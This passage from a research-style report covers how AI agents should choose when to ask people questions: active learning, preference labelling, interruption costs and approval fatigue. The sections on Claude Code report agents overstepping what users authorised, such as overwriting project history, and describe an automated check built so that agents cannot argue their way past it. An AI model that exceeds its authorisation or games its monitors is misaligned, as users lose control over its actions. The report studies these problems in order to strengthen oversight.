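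Later comparisons are less favourable. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested entropy sampling, query by committee and BALD on four text-classification datasets with three kinds of model. A given method beat random sampling in only 60.9% of cases. At least one method beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, but a designer has to choose a method before seeing the results.

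The labels were also less useful to other models. When one model chose the examples and a different one trained on them, the second model did better than with random examples in only 37.5% of cases. In the worst case, a model reached 65.2% accuracy on customer reviews with examples chosen by another model's committee, compared with 74.1% with random ones. When the task was finding names of people, places and organisations in text, selection helped consistently and the examples worked well for other models, although the gains were mostly under two points.

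*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared eight selection methods on programs that answer questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 examples. The methods included BALD and several that select examples unlike those already labelled. None reliably did better than random sampling, and some did worse.

### Why selection fails and what helps

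Karamcheti and colleagues traced the failure to "collective outliers", groups of similar examples that a model can't learn from. Some of the picture questions required reading text in the image, which the models could not do. Others depended on outside knowledge ("What does the symbol on the blanket mean?") or had several right answers ("What is on the shelf?" when there are many things on it). These examples made up 25% to 30% of the pool. The models remained uncertain about them, so the selection methods kept choosing them.

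When the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn, selection needed only a third to a half as many labels as random sampling. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. These results are good evidence about the cause, but removing outliers is not a practical remedy, because the researchers had to train on the fully labelled pool to find them.

Committees of models have the same problem. Models that can't read a sign may guess differently at what is on it, and their disagreement then looks like uncertainty that a label could reduce, even though none would. The purchasing archive might contain hundreds of requests whose only justification is "as discussed". The manager may remember the conversation and label them correctly, but the assistant can't learn the reason from the form. A "can't tell from this form" button would let the manager mark such requests, and the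 assistant could then stop selecting similar ones.

A poor early model can also misdirect the search. When the three starting examples in Lewis and Gale's experiment were unrepresentative, the search took a long time to find more members of the category. A larger random start makes this less likely, and for their theoretical analysis Mussmann and Liang also kept choosing a small share of examples at random throughout. But a random start doesn't solve the problem of outliers. Karamcheti and colleagues tried starting with as much as half of the pool, and selection still failed.

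Choosing examples in batches creates another problem. Retraining after every label can take too long, so programs often pick the 20 or 100 highest-scoring examples at once. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that this amounts to adding up the individual BALD scores as if each label provided entirely new information.

Suppose two employees asked for the same footrest. Each request scores 0.71 bits, and the two scores add up to 1.43 bits (after rounding), but the second label mostly repeats the first, so together they provide only 0.88 bits. If the second request instead set members 1 and 3 of the committee against members 2 and 4, the pair would provide the full 1.43 bits. A program can therefore score whole batches or limit how many similar examples each batch contains. Lewis and Gale used a crude version of such a limit, taking half of each batch from just above 50% and half from just below,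 so exact duplicates could rarely fill more than half of it.

The results on transfer between models matter for any company that expects to replace its assistant's model within a year or two. The company will still have the manager's 200 labels, but examples chosen because they were informative for the old model may be a poor training set for the new one. Randomly chosen examples don't carry this risk, because their selection doesn't depend on any model.

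With 200 labels available, the assistant might choose 60 requests at random and the other 140 in seven batches of 20, with at most two from any one supplier in a batch, though this split is a guess. Lowell and colleagues note that testing whether selection works on a task takes a fairly large random sample, which would use up the labels that selection was meant to save. They also found that early success did not guarantee later success.

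### Preference labels for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model on the comparisons directly.

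In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by having people compare clips of their behaviour that lasted a second or two. A committee of three reward models predicted which clip a person would prefer in each pair, and people saw the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In tests with simulated answers, this worked worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the method "a crude approximation" and wrote that pairs would ideally be chosen by the value of information.

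Their system still needed people to judge less than 1% of its behaviour, mainly because the reward model could score the rest. Having people answer throughout training also mattered. When people gave all the labels at the start of training, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Evidence from current language models is mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using preferences from automated judges. Active selection barely improved how often the judges preferred the trained model's responses, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already produces varied and informative responses, so a random sample of them is good enough.

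Active selection did make training more stable for the weakest model. When examples were selected at random and labelled by one of the judges, that model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by almost 10 points on average, because training went badly wrong in some runs. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed.

The study tested only one selection method, which picks the prompts with the most uncertain responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. That method does not measure disagreement between models, but *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tested one that does. A committee of reward models votes on the best of 20 responses to each prompt. If the committee is divided, the system asks an "oracle", which stands in for a person. Otherwise the committee labels a pair itself. For each batch, the system resets the threshold to the level that best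 separates high disagreement from low.

The table compares AERO with SEA, the closest earlier method, and with ordinary DPO, which queries the oracle about every prompt. The win rate is how often an independent automated judge preferred the model's response to a reference response, adjusted for length.

| Model | AERO: win rate (oracle labels) | SEA | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.3% (31,500) | 14.2% (45,300) | 12.9% (64,000) |
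| Llama-3-8B | 44.4% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.7% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 8.8% (64,000) |

AERO did about as well as SEA or slightly better with 30% to 40% fewer labels. To check that the committee's disagreement was responsible, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the oracle at random. They ran this check only on the smallest model, where random routing had a lower average win rate at every number of labels. Also sending the oracle the committee's less confident pairs increased the number of labels to about 38,000 without improving the result.

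AERO also discards pairs for which the individual members' predictions are close to 50%, as with the team lunch. This helped only a little, perhaps because the oracle was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question. People are less consistent, so the filter might help more with them, but the overall saving could well be smaller.

Uncertain comparisons are not always the best training data. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that selecting which pairs to label could match or beat standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Their two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. A reward model learns most from comparisons it can't yet predict, but a language model may learn more from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one. AERO reflects this difference by sending the oracle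 pairs on which the committee disagrees and, when it labels a pair itself, choosing the one with the most confident prediction.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee on the number of labels needed, based on how difficult the particular preferences are to learn. Most earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

### Sending each comparison to a person or a model

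An AI judge can label the comparisons that a developer doesn't send to people. *CoAct* (2026) calls this "co-active" preference learning, in which an oracle labels some of the pairs added in each round and the model labels the others itself. The developer then has to decide which comparisons to send to a person.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start by having a language model label everything, then look for its mistakes:

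1. A reward model trains on the language model's labels and scores both responses in every pair.
2. The system ranks the pairs by how strongly these scores support the label. Labels near the top are probably right.
3. At the very bottom, the scores strongly contradict the label, so the system reverses it without asking anyone.
4. People label pairs from just above that point, where the label is doubtful but the correct answer is unclear.
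5. A new reward model trains on the people's labels and the most reliable machine labels, and the process repeats.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a dataset of chatbot responses and one of summaries, using the human labels already in the data as people's answers. With GPT-4o as the first labeller, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the chatbot data with human labels for 6% of the dataset, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries with 7%. They describe this as matching full human annotation. The human labels all came from a quarter of each dataset, where they covered about one pair in four. The final reward model then labelled the rest.

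Language models trained on the resulting data did slightly better than those trained on human labels alone. On the chatbot data, an automated judge preferred their responses to those of the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for full human labelling and 52.5% when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labelling because it filters out noisy labels.

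They also report that each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly chosen one on the chatbot data, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. Choosing the right pairs probably accounts for only part of this. RLTHF also repeats each human label several times in the training data and leaves out doubtful machine labels, because a few hundred good labels can do little if thousands of wrong ones remain. When the researchers turned off both steps but chose pairs in the same way, accuracy on the chatbot data after five rounds was 75.8% instead of 87.7%, barely above where it started.

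Asking for labels in rounds also improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over collecting them all at once. Using many small rounds brought no clear further benefit, so Xu and colleagues recommend about two, which is convenient when the person labelling has other work to do.

RLTHF looks for mistakes where the reward model and the original label disagree, so it can miss a mistake that the language model makes consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred longer summaries, the reward model would learn the same preference, and the resulting wrong labels would rank near the top. RLTHF has people check a sample from the top, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch only major misalignment.

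Other methods try to choose the overall mixture of human and machine labels. HyPER, a 2025 method described in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures, and uses those predictions to decide which comparisons go to people. The 2026 paper's own method is for several groups with different preferences. It uses a limited number of human labels where they would most improve how well the trained model serves those groups, and an AI supplies the rest.

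Correcting an AI judge's bias in advance may not be enough. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge calibrated on one set of comparisons can still be biased on the different set that active learning selects. A comparison that looks very informative may also reveal more about the judge's bias than about what people want. The paper proposes accounting for this bias when choosing comparisons, but also shows that a poor model of the bias can cancel the benefit of doing so.

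The purchasing assistant has a similar problem when it learns from cases it decided automatically. If it saves its predicted approvals as though the manager had made them, its next version will be more confident for no good reason. Singhal and colleagues avoid this by training the language model on both kinds of label but the committee only on the oracle's. The assistant should record who made each decision, and use only the manager's own answers to train the model that predicts them.

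## Ordering questions when several agents share one person

A cut-off treats every question separately, which isn't enough when several agents depend on one person, because the others have to wait while the person answers one. Suppose the company gives each large purchase its own agent, and three agents need the manager at the same time. All three may be right to ask by their own cut-offs, but the cut-offs don't determine whose question should go first, or whether one agent should look for the answer in old orders instead.

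In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study this problem mathematically. They mention a simple remedy already in use at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable. When staffing is tight, the company can change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to staff. Wang, Liu and Wang's own method also accounts for which other questions are waiting.

### Searching, asking or carrying on

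In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time the manager would accept. In each time period, an agent can search the records, do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can also submit a question and carry on while the question is open. The manager is free in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and the penalty for delay is larger for urgent tasks.

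A failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the fact may not be on record at all. Let *r* be the chance that the fact is on record and *s* the chance that one search finds it if it is. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *rs*(1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)^*k*).

The denominator is the chance of *k* failures in a row, either because the fact isn't there or because every search missed it. If there is a 60% chance that the delivery limit is in an old order and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there, the first search has a 0.30 chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search's chance of succeeding is 0.15/0.70, about 0.21, and after two it is 0.075/0.55, about 0.14.

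An agent with no other work left needs one threshold for how many searches must fail before it asks the manager, and another for how many must fail before it stops searching while it waits for an answer. In one of the paper's examples, converted to dollars, each period of delay costs $1, an answer costs $1 of the manager's time, a search costs 10 cents, and the manager is free in half of all periods. A successful search while the question is open saves the $1 answer and an average wait of two periods, or $3 in total. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance of success, so it is worth 13 cents and the agent keeps searching. After five, the next search is worth 7 cents, less than it costs, so the agent stops.

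When the agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. If an interruption costs $1.50 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it costs $8, the agent should ask after three failures, and if it costs $60, after six.

Other work can make it better to ask earlier. Suppose an interruption costs $1, there is a 50% chance that the fact is on record, and a single search settles whether it is. The model then gives these expected costs:

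| First move | No other work left | One unit of other work left |
|---|---|---|
| Search, and ask only if that fails | $3.10 | $3.60 |
| Ask, and search if the manager is busy | $3.30 | $3.55 |
| Ask, and stop searching | $4.00 | $4.00 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent that still has to calculate shipping costs should ask first, because it can do that work while the manager answers, whereas a search would delay the work. The chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

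This depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question if a search succeeds. Without that option, asking first would cost $4.00, so the agent would search first. Withdrawal saves 5 cents here but uses more of the manager's time. If an answer cost more than $1.20 instead of $1, searching first would be cheaper again. Wang and colleagues also tested cases with repeated searches. In at least 88% of them, an extra unit of work increased the number of answers the best policy needed. A low number of questions therefore doesn't prove that an agent uses the manager's time well.

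### Which question comes first

With several agents, an obvious approach is to score each question by its urgency and the chance that a search would answer it, then put the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on an agent's own situation is always optimal. Their counterexample has three tasks:

- Task A costs $4 per period of delay, and there is a 75% chance that its missing fact is on record.
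- Task B costs $1 per period, with a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 50 cents per period, and its fact is not on record.

The manager is always free, and no other work remains. A search costs 1 cent and settles whether the fact is there, while asking costs 10 cents in total.

| Tasks waiting | Cost if the manager answers A first | Cost if the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $6.10 | $6.135 |
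| A, B and C | $7.65 | $7.36 |

When only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A, the urgent question, while B's agent searches. If C is also waiting, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting. The manager should then answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone cannot produce both orders.

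Calculating the best order exactly quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The paper's Pairwise Coordination Policy solves only the one-task and two-task problems exactly. Let *V*ᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task *i* with a manager to itself, and *V*ᵢⱼ the lowest cost of tasks *i* and *j* when they share one. The extra cost of sharing is

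Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ.

The policy estimates the cost of any set of tasks by adding up the single costs and the extra costs. In each period, it picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

In the example, the single costs are $4.10, $1.10 and $0.60. Sharing adds $0.90 for A and B, $0.50 for A and C, and $0.50 for B and C. The total is $7.70, while the true minimum is $7.36. The policy still makes the right choice because at most two questions remain after the first answer, and its estimates are exact for two questions. Wang and colleagues prove that when no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the minimum.

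They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each:

| Rule | Average cost above the minimum | Largest | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without the cost of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

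The savings of 18% to 31% over common rules come mostly from weighing searches against questions properly, which the second method also does. Accounting for the shared manager adds only 1.1% on average in these small cases, but it matters more in larger ones. In simulations, the saving over the second method grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

In a further test, agents running on an OpenAI model chose suppliers, and a scripted manager supplied the missing delivery limit. When searches were expensive and the manager was free in a quarter of periods, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than the method that ignores sharing. The predicted saving was similar, at 9.4%, but the measured figure is an average over only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them. When searches were expensive and the manager was always free, the two methods cost the same.

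These results rest on several assumptions:

- The manager's answers and successful searches are always correct.
- The system knows how likely each fact is to be on record, how likely a search is to find it, and how often the manager is free.
- The manager's availability in one period doesn't depend on the period before, and one period allows at most one answer.
- A central controller decides for all the agents.
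- An agent never goes ahead on a guess.

Moderate errors in the probabilities raised the mean gap to at most 0.74%, but the worst case was 10.3% above the minimum. The last assumption matters most for a system with a cut-off because it rules out automatic cases. A designer could use the cut-off to decide which cases need an answer and the pairwise policy to order them, but Wang and colleagues haven't tested that combination.

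### What an interruption costs

The manager spends a minute and a half answering each hard request, then needs more time to get back to their own work. Psychologists call this delay the resumption lag. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* summarises evidence that people take longer over interrupted tasks, make more errors in them and often forget to resume them.

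In laboratory tasks, the lag before people resume work is short. Participants in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* took about 2.1 seconds to resume a practised procedure after a short interruption and 4.2 seconds after a long one. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, an interruption added 485 to 639 milliseconds, depending on which step it preceded.

People doing real work have more context to rebuild after an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on architecture or security. If the purchasing manager needed ten minutes to recover, each question would take 11.5 minutes and cost about $7.70 instead of $1. For a $20 mistake, the cut-off would fall from 95% to about 62%. Asking 500 separate questions a week would be impossible,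 since recovery alone would take 83 hours.

An interruption is probably less disruptive at a natural break. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant offered 229 suggestions about code quality. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions offered just after saving finished work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of those offered mid-task, after turning down an edit by the AI. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because someone who has just rejected the AI's work may be less interested in more of it. The suggestions were also optional, so they were easier to ignore than a question that holds up an order.

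Even the possibility of a question can take attention. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use AI agents daily. Most had trouble using the few minutes an agent spent working because they couldn't tell how long it would take. Eleven switched to other work, which often absorbed them for longer than they intended. Since an agent may finish, get stuck or ask for input at any moment, a person who switches away has to keep track of both the agent and the other work.

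### Batches and budgets

Answering several questions in one session spreads the recovery time over all of them. With ten questions per session, ten minutes of recovery adds one minute to each. A question then costs about $1.67, and the cut-off for a $20 mistake rises back to about 92%.

The drawback is delay. Suppose *n* new questions arrive per hour, each costs *d* for every hour it stays open, and each session costs *R* in recovery time. If sessions are *T* hours apart, a question waits *T*/2 hours on average, so the hourly cost is *R*/*T* + *ndT*/2. This is lowest when

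*T* = √(2*R*/(*nd*)).

With 500 questions in a 40-hour week, a delay cost of 50 cents per question per hour, and $6.67 of recovery time for each interruption, the best interval between sessions is about an hour and a half. A machine part that costs $20 per hour of delay shouldn't wait for the next session, because the average delay would cost nearly $15, more than an interruption.

Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, warn of the same trade-off between fewer interruptions and late answers to urgent questions. They recommend keeping questions that can wait visible but unobtrusive, and using a stronger signal for urgent ones. Email raises a similar problem. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* cites studies linking frequent email interruptions to overload and stress, but notes that many workers need to stay connected to do their jobs. Batching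 is therefore unlikely to suit everyone, and long sessions can also cause problems if the manager's attention fades.

A designer can also limit the number of questions directly. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a daily limit on the questions a simulated household robot can ask. Each hour, the robot infers what a simulated person intends to do and what help they need, and it can ask about either. Once it reaches the limit, it has to act on its own prediction. The robot learns from the answers over several days. Two of the trained versions tended to ask often at first and less later, and they balanced accuracy against the number of questions better than most versions that relied on prompting alone.

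He and colleagues score that balance as accuracy/(1 + questions per step). A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asks at half the steps, it needs more than 90% accuracy to beat that score. The formula penalizes every question equally and doesn't account for the stakes, so it would suit a purchasing manager poorly.

The reward used to train their main version has a similar limitation. The robot gets 1 point for acting correctly and loses 1 for acting wrongly. It gets 1 point for asking a question it needed to ask and 0 for one it didn't, minus a fixed deduction for every question. If each step is considered on its own, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above one in three, even with no deduction. A designer who wants a 95% cut-off would need a much heavier penalty for mistakes.

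### Learning when help is useful

A robot can also learn from experience when a person's help makes a difference. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a system on simulated missions to request help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and the operator was likely to improve matters. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area, and also had to check objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules (such as the robot barely moving for 12 seconds), and one with the learned alerts.

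| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest without any alerts, presumably because people had to keep watching for trouble themselves. A well-chosen question can therefore save attention, even though answering it takes some. The study had only one robot per operator, and Jiang and colleagues leave several robots sharing one operator to future work.

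### When an answer still helps

Waiting for a convenient moment makes sense only if the answer will still be useful by then. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from AI agents' task instructions and supplied it at different points in the work, using 84 altered instructions in more than 6,000 runs. Timing had the clearest effect on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that use software tools. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was the goal (such as what the agent should produce) or an input (such as which data to use).

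| When the agent got the information | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A mistaken goal affects nearly everything the agent does, so learning the goal had lost most of its benefit by 30% of the way through the task. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually and still helped a little at the halfway point.

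The paper's results don't support, as a general rule, its summary's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On a set of programming tasks, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. The samples are also small: the goal column covers 18 combinations of model and task, and the input column covers 28.

When the models could choose when to ask, they asked too late for questions about goals. Out of 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better. For the purchasing agents, a question such as "Is this for the Leeds office or for the whole company?" should reach the manager before the agent starts comparing suppliers, even if that means interrupting the manager.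 A question about which price list to use can usually wait for the next session.

Good timing doesn't help if the question is about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had simulated users with different backgrounds give agents the same web tasks in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its results on the reworded requests. When it received the original instructions for tasks such as placing an order, the forced question reduced completion from 58% to 47%, because the simulated users added constraints that weren't part of the task. A real manager might also add constraints when asked an unnecessary question, so an agent should reread the request before it searches old orders or asks anyone.

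## How repeated questions wear down attention

So far the person's error rate, *h*, has not depended on how many questions came before, but a manager who has just clicked "approve" forty times may hardly read the forty-first request. Suppose the purchasing assistant is 90% confident that approval is right, and a wrong approval costs $20. If the manager catches every bad request, a question that costs $1 to ask saves $2 on average. If the manager catches only one bad request in seven, the same question saves about 29 cents, which is less than it costs. Asking too many predictable questions can therefore make the uncertain ones not worth asking either.

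### Approval prompts in a coding agent

The most detailed data come from Claude Code, whose users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. Plans are rarer than prompts, but they also contain more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Users may reject plans more often partly because plans contain enough detail to disagree with.

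Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, Anthropic found, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. One interactive session in four started with the prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

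Approval clicks measure only part of the care people take. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, found that developers did little monitoring while an agent worked, but set limits beforehand and reviewed the results afterwards. Later review lets developers fix a badly written function, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

### An experiment with a planted command

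To test users' attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

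| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the check stopped 89.0%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

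The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster to begin with. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so the decline during a session explains only part of the failure.

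The study has other limits. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones.

In a second comparison, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all of them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't apply to ordinary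 use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### How the automated check divides cases

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how the check sorts actions:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. The user's own narrow rules still apply, but the system suspends any that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
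2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. A fast filter gives every other action a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking.
4. If the filter objects, a slower review reasons through the same material and decides.

The filter and the review receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use its explanations to get past them.

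Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the slower review reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user authorised, the review raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

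In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A purchasing assistant could make the same mistake by treating a manager's approval of a conference trip as permission to pay a non-refundable hotel deposit.

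When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, usually without asking the user. Most false alarms therefore lead only to a retry and don't interrupt the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully examines every action, auto mode is arguably worse than manual approval.

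### Why clicks are the wrong target

The experiment with the planted commands also shows a problem with training a system to predict clicks, because a program that stops nothing would have agreed with the testers far more often than Anthropic's check did. Always predicting "approve" would have matched the testers on 910 of the 1,053 commands (86%), while Anthropic's check matched them on only 247 (23%).

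Calibrating against hurried clicks wouldn't reveal the problem. If users approve 97% of prompts, as they do in Claude Code, a program that approves everything disagrees with their clicks only 3% of the time, so with enough data it would meet a 5% target and handle every case automatically. Predicting the clicks better wouldn't help either, because even a perfect model of the testers would stop only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and that share would fall as the session went on.

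The target therefore has to be a person's considered judgement, which can differ from what they click. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people first said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. They then supervised a simulated assistant. In the group that had set standing rules, the assistant asked about 56 actions that the same person had earlier said it should never take, and people approved 24 of them. Some may have clicked carelessly, while others may have changed their minds on seeing the details. The study's results don't show which happened in each case, so the earlier answer can't be assumed to be the considered one.

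Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger if developers train agents on approvals. Tired reviewers tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training would favour such plans. Reviewers would then check plans less carefully and approve more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

### Collecting considered answers

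Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, they conclude that people may repeatedly approve requests because of fatigue or deadline pressure, and that clicking "allow" many times is not enough evidence that a person wants the decision automated.

Refusals and later corrections are probably more informative than approvals, because refusing interrupts the work and people seldom do it by reflex. Anthropic built its set of 52 overstepping actions from those that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. However, a set built this way leaves out mistakes nobody noticed.

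The designer can also change how the system asks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people sometimes record their own decision before they see the system's recommendation, because seeing the recommendation first biases them towards it. For high-stakes cases, they suggest prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" The system can also ask about decisions afterwards. At the end of the simulated-assistant study, participants saw a list of everything the assistant had done and marked each item "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure".

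Finally, the system can record how long the person spent on each answer and how many questions came before it, and give hurried answers less weight in training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. A manager who learns that slow answers count for more may also wait before clicking without giving the question more thought.

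The purchasing manager could re-examine 20 past requests each Monday before new questions arrive, with the order history visible but the assistant's prediction and the original decision hidden. At three minutes each, this takes an hour. If the manager reverses three of the original decisions, the designer has a rough sign that the recorded clicks are unreliable. Over ten weeks, the company would collect 200 careful answers for training or calibration, and random audits of cases the assistant handled automatically can supply more.

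### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in response to something a person has seen many times. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, studied it with brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment. Over three weeks in the field, people became much less likely to heed permission warnings. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, adherence declined more slowly and was still high at the end. The same team reports, in a passage that appears in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), that attention partly recovered from one day to the next when people saw no warnings, but not enough to offset the decline over the working week.

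People can even be habituated to a warning they have never seen before. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (*The Fog of Warnings*, 2019) found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how similar the two messages looked, and fatigue did not explain it. In three later experiments, also published as *The Fog of Warnings*, the effect was weaker when the two messages looked different or called for different responses.

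This is direct evidence that predictable messages can make people respond worse to an important one, so replacing questions with notifications may not save much attention. If the purchasing assistant orders printer paper automatically but sends the manager a notice with an "OK" button each time, the manager may dismiss a similar-looking question about a $10,000 deposit. The deposit question should have its own layout and require a different response, such as typing the amount.

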